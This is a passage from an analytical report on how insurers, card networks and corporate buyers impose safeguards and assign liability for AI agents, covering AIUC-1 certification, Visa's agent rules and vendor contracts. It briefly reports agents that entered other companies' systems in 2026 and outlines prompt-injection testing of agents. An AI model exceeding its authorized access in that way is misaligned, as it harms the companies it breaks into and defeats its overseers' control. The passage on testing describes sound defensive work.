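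CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States and argues that it is "regulating by withdrawal", because a business will not do what it can't insure. This seems too strong, since policies that don't mention AI still cover some AI losses and many companies run agents without checking their insurance. A company that doesn't know about an exclusion will not become more careful because of it, and will find out only after an accident that it has to pay. If it can't pay, the injured person bears the loss.

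### Cyber policies after the 2026 incidents

Cyber insurers have been more reluctant to withdraw cover. If an agent enters a company's systems, the company can claim on its own cyber policy for the investigation, repairs and lost business without proving that the agent's developer was negligent. Cyber insurers therefore have a direct reason to care about incidents like those of summer 2026, even though those caused no reported damage.

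Some insurers had begun to limit their exposure earlier. Life Insurance International cites an April Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley had drafted tighter limits for certain AI-related claims. One of QBE's limits concerned "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model and use it without paying. According to AI Directory, a $5 million policy would pay only about $250,000 for such a loss. Rough Notes reports that Chubb covers some AI losses but excludes incidents that cause "widespread" losses at the same time. That exclusion would rule out cover for the billion-dollar year in the example above, but not for the ordinary years.

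After the incidents, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley reviewed their wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most were clarifying how existing cover applied to AI, and few were adding exclusions. Clarification is necessary because cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in or a stolen password. A company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one, move through the system and expose customers' data. Insurers and their customers could reasonably disagree about whether the policy pays, because there was no outside attacker and the company had authorized the access.

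QBE holds that AI makes existing cyber risks larger without creating a new kind, so a conventional cyber incident remains covered when AI causes it. Other insurers were discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that harm many organizations and for costly decisions by agents that worked as designed. Excluding such decisions would leave out much of what businesses fear from agents. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

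### AIUC-1: a standard with insurance attached

A few companies instead sell insurance specifically for agents. The most ambitious is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which three founders launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had worked at Anthropic and that another founder came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kvist argues that insurance gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk, much as car insurers charge lower premiums for cars with airbags.

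AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. A company that wants a certificate chooses an accredited auditor, which collects evidence about its controls and writes a report. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, which put the agent through simulated attacks and difficult situations, many of them based on real failures. In a prompt injection, for example, the testers hide instructions in material that the agent reads and see whether it follows them. Other tests look for leaked data, invented facts and actions that nobody authorized. The company must renew the certificate every year, and AIUC repeats technical tests at least every three months, which is sensible because models change so quickly.

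The certificate then leads to insurance, which covers losses including those from false outputs, leaked data and faulty actions with outside tools, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. Safer systems get better terms, and owners of riskier ones must fix the problems before they can buy a policy. Boiler insurers imposed the same kind of private condition.

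ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support and sales, was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs' announcement does not give the policy's limit, its price, or the number of tests the agents failed at first, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk the insurer took or how much the process improved the product. The company says one of its customers earned a certificate in four weeks for a voice agent that handles property inquiries.

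AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. A certifier that refuses to certify too many customers loses their fees, and AIUC would lose their premiums too. The auditors also compete for repeat business. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so a vendor can decide which of its products to certify and with which tools.

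AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify carefully, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The credit rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist credits "leading insurers" with offering the cover, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk. If AIUC mainly earned fees while those insurers paid the claims, its incentive would be weaker, though the insurers could still stop backing its certificates if certified agents caused heavy losses. Published claims records would settle much of this, but the business is too new to have them.

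Outside supervision could also help. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' association that governs a widely used security report for software vendors, joined AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). But even a strict certificate covers only the product that a vendor submits, whereas the agents that entered other companies' systems in 2026 did so during developers' own tests.

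### Other insurance for AI

Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla sell cover for particular AI failures, such as a model that performs worse than promised. Armilla evaluates a customer's system before insuring it. *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* states that Armilla may offer better terms to firms with an independent certificate for how they manage AI. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*).

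Testudo, a startup selling through the Lloyd's of London market, planned a broader policy that would pay when generative AI causes injury, property damage or financial loss to someone else. It promised customers they would not face time-consuming audits, and at first it declined to cover AI developers or vendors that modify a model to build their own product. The policy would therefore compensate some victims of AI, but Testudo would do little to examine its customers' AI and would not examine the developers and vendors best placed to make it safer.

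### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Legal scholars disagreed about whether insurers could regulate their customers effectively long before anyone sold insurance for AI agents. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often do a regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. Insurers have data on what causes losses, and they lose money when they misjudge a risk. They can also inspect customers, demand precautions, charge careful customers lower premiums and refuse to cover the riskiest ones.

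Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers usually have too little incentive and too little knowledge to do this. An insurer can profit from covering a dangerous activity as long as it charges enough, so it needs to predict losses more than it needs to prevent them. Competition further weakens the incentive to prevent losses, as Trout also notes.

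Cyber insurance is the closest test, and its early record supports Abraham and Schwarcz. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at RAND studied the documents that American cyber insurers had filed with regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for a customer's security practices. Poor pricing hurt insurers. Semafor reports that they suffered massive losses on cyber risks in the 2010s, and later raised premiums, narrowed their cover and adopted better risk models.

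After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers also made multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cover. This is roughly what Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect, but it took years of expensive claims. Security experts also already recommended the safeguard, and an insurer could check for it with a question on a form. Trout, however, cites research in which insurers' lawyers helped to conceal what investigators had learned from breaches.

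For agents, the obvious equivalents are approval before large payments, restricted permissions and complete logs. An insurer could require all of these without understanding how a language model works. Insuraviews' analysts expect some AI exclusions to develop in this direction, restoring cover for companies that disclose their use of AI and can have it audited. Disclosure and auditability would then become conditions set by private insurers. Each side of the dispute can currently cite an example from the market, since AIUC sells tests while Testudo sells cover that doesn't require audits. Customers who only want a policy to show their business partners may well prefer Testudo's approach.

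### Insurers and public rules

Insurers' best-documented requests to government over AI are for permission to exclude AI-related risks from their policies. AIG, for instance, told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims related to it would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers also face public rules on AI, but those reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) concern insurers' own use of it, for example in setting prices and handling claims.

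It is less clear whether insurers have also lobbied for safeguards on other companies' agents. Neither Insurance Journal nor Big "I" mentions such a campaign, but their articles are about policy wording, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Insurers probably have little reason to lobby, because excluding a risk with a two-page form saves them almost the whole loss at once, and a campaign for a law would have to be worth more than that. A company like AIUC would have more reason, because it has no business if it excludes agents and would gain customers from a law that required certification or insurance.

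LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes such a law for developers of the most advanced models in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The paper responds to plans for governments to license private organizations to check developers' safety work. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program of this kind, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. In most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judged their safety would lose money by being too lenient.

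Compulsory insurance would also give injured people an insurer to collect from, whereas developers can now go without cover or set aside their own money. But insurers could still exclude the worst losses unless the law specified what a policy must include. If liability law is weak, insurers would also expect to pay little and have little reason to inspect. A requirement on developers would not cover deployers. Many accidents will happen because a company gave an ordinary agent too many permissions, and covering those would take something closer to compulsory car insurance.

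The hardest problem is the size of the potential losses. The amount of OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks is disputed, and the highest figure Semafor reported was $300 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warns in its stock market prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to carry the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and committed the federal government to covering the next $500 million. It also capped the operators' total liability. A similar law for AI would give insurers a manageable share of the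 risk and a reason to inspect, but taxpayers and uncompensated victims would bear the losses above the insurers' share.

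## Payment networks: who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Many insurers would rather avoid AI agents, but the card networks want to handle the agents' purchases. Visa and Mastercard connect the shopper's bank, called the issuer, with the merchant's bank, called the acquirer. Each network writes rules that its banks must follow and pass on to merchants by contract. If a shopper disputes a charge, the issuer can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The merchant then loses the money unless it can show that the sale was valid. American Express issues many of its own cards and deals with merchants more directly, so it can change its terms without persuading thousands of banks.

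A network can therefore impose a safeguard on a large part of the economy without waiting for a law. The history of card fraud suggests that its choice of safeguard depends heavily on who bears the losses.

### How liability shaped card security

In the late 1960s, American banks mailed out millions of unrequested credit cards, and thieves stole many of them from the mail. Congress banned the practice in 1970 and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gave similar protection to people using debit cards and cash machines. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing the loss is liable for at most $50. One who waits longer can lose up to $500, or more if they ignore a statement for over 60 days. The bank has to prove that a disputed withdrawal was authorized.

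British customers had much weaker protection at first. Banks there insisted that their cash machines did not make mistakes, so a customer who reported a "phantom withdrawal" had to prove that the machine was wrong. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 survey of banking system failures, the computer scientist Ross Anderson found that most frauds came from errors in implementation and management, and few from attacks on the encryption. The main causes were program bugs, cards stolen from the mail and theft by bank staff. Careful banks could have prevented much of this, but British banks could usually blame the customer instead.

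Sometimes the banks blamed a bystander. One taxi driver was accused of stealing £50 after a colleague had a phantom withdrawal, and the case collapsed when the defense asked for evidence that the bank's system was secure. A government minister had put the error rate of cash machines at 1 in 1.5 million transactions. The banks later admitted to 1 in 34,000, which implies about 30,000 errors a year in a country making a billion withdrawals.

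A New York court had already believed a customer over her bank in 1980. Anderson argued that American banks took more care because they generally had to pay for disputed withdrawals. His later paper, "Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001), added that they had spent less on security than European banks, but more effectively. *Re: Most People don't Think about Security* (1994), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, countered that American banks were no more secure and were simply better at covering up fraud. Banks in different countries differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of liability, but it fits what happened when liability changed.

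British customers eventually organized. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) recalls being an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. The average claim was £1,000, too little to justify a separate case against a bank. According to *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking*, a lawyer combined the claims and used legal aid, so no single customer had to pay for the campaign. Cryptomathic's *Phantom cash machine withdrawals can haunt customers* explains that by 2008 British customers were usually liable for at most £50, unless they had been "grossly negligent". Banks still rejected some claims.

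With less room to make cardholders pay, the networks put more pressure on merchants. In 2004 they combined their separate security programs into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. It requires any company that handles card numbers to encrypt them in transit, restrict access to them, keep logs and test its systems. An acquirer can fine a merchant that fails to comply, or stop processing its payments. But passing an assessment does not guarantee safety. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, which had been certified only weeks earlier.

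The networks used liability more directly in October 2015. Until then, the issuer usually paid when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. Under the new rule, the loss fell on the merchant's side if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. This gave merchants a strong reason to upgrade their terminals, and by March 2019 Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen 87 percent at those that did. Thieves responded by moving online, where chips don't prevent fraud. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, but remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total losses increased.

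### Visa's rules for agents

The usual checks on remote purchases work badly when the buyer is an agent. Online merchants often use a system called 3-D Secure, which passes details such as the shopper's device and location to the card issuer. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, explains that an agent running in a data center looks suspicious because it has no typing rhythm or screen activity. The issuer then asks for a fingerprint or a texted code, which the agent can't supply, and the purchase fails.

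Visa responded with rules specifically for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the first version to April 18, 2026, and Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes the edition of October 24. Chargeflow sells software for fighting chargebacks, so it has reason to emphasize merchants' risks, but it cites the rules by number.

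A company that runs purchasing agents must first register with Visa, which can disqualify it later. Visa keeps a registry so it can check an agent's digital signature when the agent retrieves payment details. Before storing a card or acting on instructions, the company must verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent. Every instruction has an expiry date, and repeat orders need separate consent.

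The agent must buy within criteria set by the cardholder. It pays with a token, a substitute card number that a thief can't use outside its permitted purpose. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a shopper who asks for a particular pair of shoes with a limit of $100. Visa promises to check each purchase against such limits in real time. After the purchase, the provider must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

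These private conditions include several familiar forms of oversight, but TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* points out that the records show what the agent bought and not why it chose that item over another. If an agent misreads a request, the confirmation will look the same as one for a correct purchase.

The last important rule, 4.1.23.10, makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish. The network's rules don't automatically make the provider liable to the cardholder, even though the provider can build and inspect the agent and the cardholder did not build it and can't inspect it.

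### Whether zero liability still applies

Visa has long promised that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized purchases. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) reports that Visa has publicly confirmed that this promise covers purchases that agents initiate. This coverage seems to contradict the rule on cardholder responsibility.

The zero-liability promise and the rule are compatible if the promise applies to purchases the cardholder never authorized and the rule applies to purchases by an agent the cardholder appointed. Suppose a criminal steals a shopper's card number and loads it into an agent. The shopper never appointed that agent, so zero liability should apply. If the shopper's own registered agent buys a lamp the shopper dislikes but stays within its budget, the lamp counts as the shopper's purchase under the rule. The shopper can still complain if the lamp arrives broken,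 as if they had chosen it in person.

The outcome is less clear when an appointed agent breaks its limits. Visa requires agents to stay within the cardholder's criteria, so a $200 purchase on a $100 limit would violate its rules. But Chargeflow says that the responsibility rule covers "any" action by the provider and that Visa has not told issuers how to weigh the rule in a dispute. A bank could reasonably decide such a case either way.

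The rule also binds shoppers less than it sounds. Visa says its rulebook governs the financial institutions in its system. A shopper's rights come from federal law and the agreement with the issuer, and a network can't remove rights that the law guarantees. The rule is most likely to matter when an issuer decides whether to accept a fraud claim, or when a merchant responds to one.

### Mastercard, American Express and the protocols

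Mastercard also registers agents. Under its Agent Pay program, it issues tokens tied to a particular registered agent and, before the sale, records what the buyer intends to buy. But FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents, and Chargeflow found no dispute policy on the Agent Pay pages. Banks and merchants therefore have to apply rules written for human shoppers.

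American Express went further in April 2026, when it announced Agent Purchase Protection. It promises to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake if the cardholder approved the agent and the agent sent a signed record of what the cardholder intended to buy. Chargeflow notes that the announcement does not explain how American Express will treat merchants. The company could pay for mistakes itself or try to recover the money from merchants. If it pays, it will have a financial reason to keep error-prone agents off its network, just as American banks had a financial reason to fix their cash machines.

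Technology companies have meanwhile written protocols, shared formats that let agents, merchants and payment companies exchange this information. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describes how merchants can check a cryptographic signature to distinguish approved agents from hostile bots. The agent also sends data identifying the customer and a signed summary of the payment details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed permissions, called mandates. One records the purchase and the user's consent, and the other approves a specific amount. A prompt injection might cause an agent to order something else, but the new order wouldn't match the mandate.

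OpenAI and the payment company Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which uses a payment token limited to one merchant and a set total. Its guidance makes the seller responsible for refunds and chargebacks. Most of these systems do the same, because the company selling the goods remains the "merchant of record". A signed mandate helps the seller win a dispute, but none of these protocols makes the agent's provider pay for the dispute.

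OpenAI chose a more cautious design for its own payment product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet, built with all three networks, that requires a security check for every purchase. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. If an important detail changes, the user must approve the purchase again. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that American Express customers with a cheaper ChatGPT subscription began getting access in December and must also approve each purchase.

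The approval step gives the user a chance to catch mistakes and gives the merchant evidence of consent. It also protects OpenAI, whose terms state that it does not decide or fund refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it. But the step may not last. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category and time.

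### A useless $600 flight

Suppose a traveler asks an agent to book a flight from London to Denver for no more than $600, arriving on Friday with at most one stop. The agent buys a nonrefundable $600 ticket with a one-hour connection in Chicago, where the traveler must clear customs and recheck a bag. The booking meets every instruction, but the traveler will almost certainly miss the second flight. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by Goodwin, another law firm, uses a similar connection to illustrate how much an instruction can leave out.

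Airline rules may let the traveler undo the purchase without relying on payment law. For flights booked at least a week before departure, US rules require airlines either to hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Many airlines choose the refund. If the traveler notices the mistake after 24 hours, or the flight leaves in less than a week, the outcome depends on how the agent paid.

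| Payment | The traveler's best argument | Who probably bears the $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card, under Regulation E | The agent had no authority to buy a useless ticket | The traveler |
| Credit card, under Regulation Z | The airline did not deliver what was agreed | The traveler, or the airline if the claim succeeds |
| Visa card, under the network's rules | The ticket was not as described | The traveler, or the airline if the claim succeeds |
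| American Express card with agent protection | The agent made a mistake | American Express or the airline, if the booking counts as a mistake |
| Stablecoin | None that the payment system recognizes | The traveler |

Regulation E implements the 1978 act for debit cards and bank accounts. If a consumer gives someone else the means to pay, the regulation generally treats that person's payments as authorized, even those the consumer didn't want, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Goodwin expects the same to apply to an AI agent. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and the consumer may have no claim for an unauthorized payment. No regulator has yet ruled on how the definition of "unauthorized" applies to agents.

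Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the cardholder's liability to $50 only if whoever made the purchase had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The traveler gave the agent at least one of these, so the limit doesn't apply. But a credit card customer can also dispute goods or services that were not accepted or not delivered as agreed. The airline would answer that it offered the flight as advertised. If the issuer sided with the traveler anyway, Goodwin notes, the merchant would bear the loss in practice. The airline would then pay for the agent's poor judgment, although it had no part in choosing the ticket.

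Visa's rules apply on top of either law. The cardholder responsibility rule would count against a claim of fraud. If the issuer accepted the claim anyway, it would probably have to pay, because issuers usually bear fraud losses on authenticated purchases made with tokens. If the cardholder claimed instead that the ticket was "not as described", the airline would risk the loss, but it could produce the itinerary as evidence. The payment processor Worldpay makes the same distinction in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, and considers liability for outright fraud much easier to assign than liability for a purchase in which the agent misunderstood its instructions.

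The American Express promise comes closest to covering this loss. But the agent obeyed every written instruction, so American Express would have to decide whether a mistake includes failing to notice something any experienced traveler would have seen.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent receive a request for payment, sign it and settle at once in stablecoins. These payments carry no right to a chargeback. FBT Gibbons explains that stablecoin issuers can often freeze the tokens, but usually do so only at the request of a court or the police. The traveler could ask the airline for a refund but would have to accept its answer.

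The traveler might have a claim against the company that provides the agent, whichever way the agent paid. Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases one at a time, based on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Few people would hire a lawyer over $600, so providers will seldom have to defend their agents' decisions in court unless many customers combine their claims, as the British cash-machine users did.

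### What merchants stand to lose

Merchants have more at stake because they face many disputes, and each one counts against them even if they later recover the money. In the United States and several other regions, Visa puts a merchant into a monitoring program if fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5 percent of its remote sales and number at least 1,500 in a month. Chargeflow offers a simplified calculation with invented figures. A merchant has disputes on 0.6 percent of ordinary orders and 6 percent of agent orders. If agents place 10 percent of its orders, the overall rate is

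0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 0.6% = 1.14%

If ag让ents' share of orders doubles to 20 percent, the merchant's overall dispute rate rises to 1.68 percent, above the threshold. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agent orders, so the assumed 6 percent could be far too high. But a merchant that fears a high rate has good reason to demand proof of what the customer approved, or to refuse agent orders.

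A large retailer can make the agent's provider promise to cover such losses. Goodwin doubts that smaller merchants have the bargaining power to do the same. They have a clear interest in oversight but mostly have to accept whatever safeguards the networks choose.

### What the networks want

The networks earn money when people pay by card, so they want agents to buy often and pay by card. EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* interprets Visa's work on agents as a defense of its position. Stablecoin payments could cost merchants less than card fees, and an agent told to find the lowest total price might choose them automatically. Visa has built a service that lets agents pay with other networks' cards, which suggests it wants to supply the connection agents pay through as well as its own cards.

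Growth in purchases by agents depends on trust. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* (2026), the Visa executive Rubail Birwadker argues that shopping by agents will grow only with identity checks, permissions and risk controls. Visa sells these services and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. By July 2026, agents were making live purchases from four European merchants with cards from more than 30 issuers. A few widely reported disasters could have stopped that expansion.

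A payment network does well on two parts of the test for when a group pushes: it is almost certain to succeed, because it writes the rules, and its costs are low. It can therefore demand safeguards that an association of shoppers would have little hope of winning. The same power makes it easy to shift risk onto others. Visa has done both by requiring providers to identify their agents and keep records, and by making cardholders responsible for the results.

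Payment networks have strong reasons to prevent fraud and weaker ones to prevent agents' bad judgment. Fraud with a stolen card costs an issuer or merchant money and scares customers away, whereas the network still earns its fee when an agent books an unsuitable flight, and only one traveler is unhappy. Concern for their reputation limits how many bad purchases networks will tolerate, and competition from American Express may limit this further if shoppers learn to ask which card covers agents' mistakes.

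### The banks and public rules

Banks expect to receive the complaints, no matter who is legally responsible. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, published *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) after a two-day meeting with banks, networks, merchants, AI developers, regulators and consumer advocates. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and that new payment systems may lack the protections that cards offer. It credits the 1978 act with giving people enough confidence to switch from cash and checks to electronic payments.

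The association suggests private network rules for agents, covering developers and merchants as well as banks, rather than a similar law from Congress. It considers immediate changes in the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. Banks have an obvious reason to prefer network rules, which could make developers share the cost of agents' mistakes. A new law might make banks refund those mistakes, as the old one made them refund stolen money. Banks can also protect themselves by restricting agents' use of their cards, as Goodwin points out.

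Britain has a public rule for a related problem, in which criminals trick people into sending them bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked this way, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Older protections didn't help these customers because they covered only unauthorized payments. Making both firms pay gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers, which it lacked when the victim bore the loss.

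The British rule would not refund the flight, since it excludes card payments and the airline is not a criminal. But it does show that a government can assign the loss on an authorized payment to companies able to prevent it. A comparable rule for agents could split the loss on unreasonable purchases between the provider and the issuer. "Unreasonable" would be hard to define, because some shoppers who simply regretted a purchase would blame the agent.

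The European Commission has proposed regulating the instructions instead. Article 26 of its draft Digital Fairness Act, published in November 2026, would let consumers choose whether their agent must confirm every contract, only some, or none. A provider that earns money from recommending a deal would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, and the proposal doesn't settle who pays for a chargeback.

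### Harm that is not a payment

The disclosure duty in the European proposal addresses a harm that rarely shows up in payment records. An agent that steers purchases toward its provider's partners may still stay within budget, send a valid signature and deliver exactly what it ordered, so the shopper has no grounds to dispute the payment.

Card rules are even less useful when an agent deletes files, leaks private messages or breaks into another company's computers. A chargeback only refunds a purchase, so Hugging Face could not have used one to recover its losses from the 2026 intrusion. Visa could in principle disqualify a provider whose agents behaved dangerously elsewhere, but the threat of losing card payments would worry a shopping company much more than one whose agents only wrote code or managed servers.

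## Companies and governments that buy agents

If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the compensation the company can recover depends mostly on its contract with the agent's vendor. Buyers can ask for safeguards each time they sign or renew a contract, so they have more chances than most groups to demand oversight. Buyers mainly use these chances to prevent losses they would otherwise pay for themselves.

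### What a deployer stands to lose

A deployer's own data and money are at risk first, but its customers can also make claims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, but an agent that can change bookings might make the same mistake with thousands of passengers. Regulators can also impose fines. Under EU data protection law, a company remains responsible for personal data that it hands to a supplier, and fines for the most serious violations can reach 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

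Other losses never reach the deployer. Suppose a retailer's agent checks competitors' prices so often that a small shop's website goes down for a day. The shop might have a legal claim, but it would first have to find out whose agent was responsible, and the search would cost more than it made in a day's sales. The retailer pays nothing and may never learn what happened, so its purchasing department has no financial reason to ask the vendor to limit how heavily the agent uses other people's websites.

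### How liability caps divide the loss

Vendors usually limit what they will pay if their product fails. A common cap in business software contracts is the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and some get an indemnity for certain third-party claims. Indemnities tend to be narrow. One for copyright claims, for example, would not help a company whose agent had deleted its records.

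Suppose a company pays $120,000 a year for an agent, and the agent causes $3 million of damage to the company and its customers. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the vendor would pay $120,000, or 4 percent of the damage. The company would bear the other $2.88 million unless it had insurance or could pass some of the loss to its customers through its own terms of sale.

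The cap also affects who wants a safeguard. For example, an extra approval step might cost $20,000 a year and prevent $75,000 of expected annual damage by halving the chance of an accident. The step would be worth having, but it would save the vendor only $3,000 in expected payments, compared with $72,000 for the buyer. Unless the vendor fears for its reputation, it will add the step only if the buyer asks and pays for it. A buyer that understands the risk should be glad to do so.

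If the same agent also had a 5 percent chance of causing $3 million of damage to outsiders who could never trace it, a safeguard against that damage would be worth just as much to society. But neither the vendor nor the buyer would pay $20,000 for it, because it would save them nothing.

### Turning the buyer's worries into safeguards

A large buyer typically starts by sending the vendor a security questionnaire about how it stores data, tests its product and handles incidents. The buyer may then ask for evidence, such as an auditor's report or a certificate like AIUC-1. The contract can turn the vendor's answers into promises and give the buyer a right to check them. A questionnaire alone is weak protection because the vendor writes the answers and wants the sale.

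Buyers also have to decide what an agent may do inside their systems. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* gives the example of an agent that matches invoices and flags discrepancies but can't release money without passing the case to someone else. A compliance agent might gather documents but stop before filing a report with a regulator. Companies log each agent's instructions, model version, retrieved data and results so that they can reconstruct mistakes. Some buy other products that monitor agents and block unusual actions.

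These limits work even when the vendor has promised very little, because the buyer controls the accounts. They also take away some of the speed the buyer was paying for. PYMNTS cites reporting by Fortune that companies were adopting agents faster despite internal concerns about trust and accountability, while their risk and compliance staff wanted clearer rules before giving agents more autonomy. This suggests worried companies restrict agents more often than they refuse to buy them, though the evidence is a general impression from executives rather than a count.

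### Why banks demand more

Banks have unusually strong reasons to check their vendors. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators told banks in June 2023 guidance that using an outside supplier does not reduce their own responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. A bank keeps that responsibility even if the vendor reimburses it for a loss. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further. Since January 2025, it has required a bank's contract with any technology supplier that supports an important function to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier.

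The public rule here binds the bank, which then imposes private conditions on its vendors. The bank has less reason to offload the risk, because an examiner will still ask why it gave an unreliable agent access to its accounts.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has also publicly pressed its suppliers on security. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025), Patrick Opet, the bank's chief information security officer, urged software companies to put security ahead of rushing out new features and to build it in or turn it on by default. The letter is about online software in general, but one of its examples, quoted in TechRadar's *Largest bank in the world issues stark security warning*, is an AI calendar service that connects directly to a company's email. A criminal who broke into that service could reach the company's messages without attacking the company itself.

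Opet's letter referred to incidents at the bank's suppliers over the previous three years, Banking Dive reports, and complained, according to Finextra, that companies have little choice but to rely on a small set of providers. Even JPMorgan probably couldn't get everything it wanted in private negotiations, or it would have had less need for an open letter. One response is to work with smaller vendors, as Lori Beer, a senior technology executive at the bank, recommends in American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking, No. 5, Lori Beer, JPMorganChase*. A smaller vendor may accept stricter terms, but it will have less money to pay for a serious accident.

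JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), updated that December, requires suppliers to collect security logs in a central system, protect them from alteration and look for signs of attack. Suppliers must also test their defenses at set intervals, including through exercises in which testers play the attacker, and tell the bank about any change that materially affects its services before making it. Advance notice of changes would be valuable for agents, since the models behind them change so often.

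These are general security controls, and some are hard to apply to agents. Suppliers must be able to trace every account to an individual user, and accounts can't be shared. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log will show the employee's name whichever of them acted. A supplier could give each agent its own account and make a named person responsible for it, but the bank would have to decide whether that meets a rule apparently written for people.

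The requirements also focus on the bank's own losses. For instance, suppliers must inspect traffic leaving their networks and block connections to known malicious sites. This could stop an infected computer from sending the bank's data to criminals, but it would do little to stop a supplier's agent from breaking into an innocent company, whose site would not be on a list of malicious ones. The 2025 update removed one duty, an explicit obligation to notify the bank about fraud and threat events, although suppliers must still report promptly if they lose or misuse personal information.

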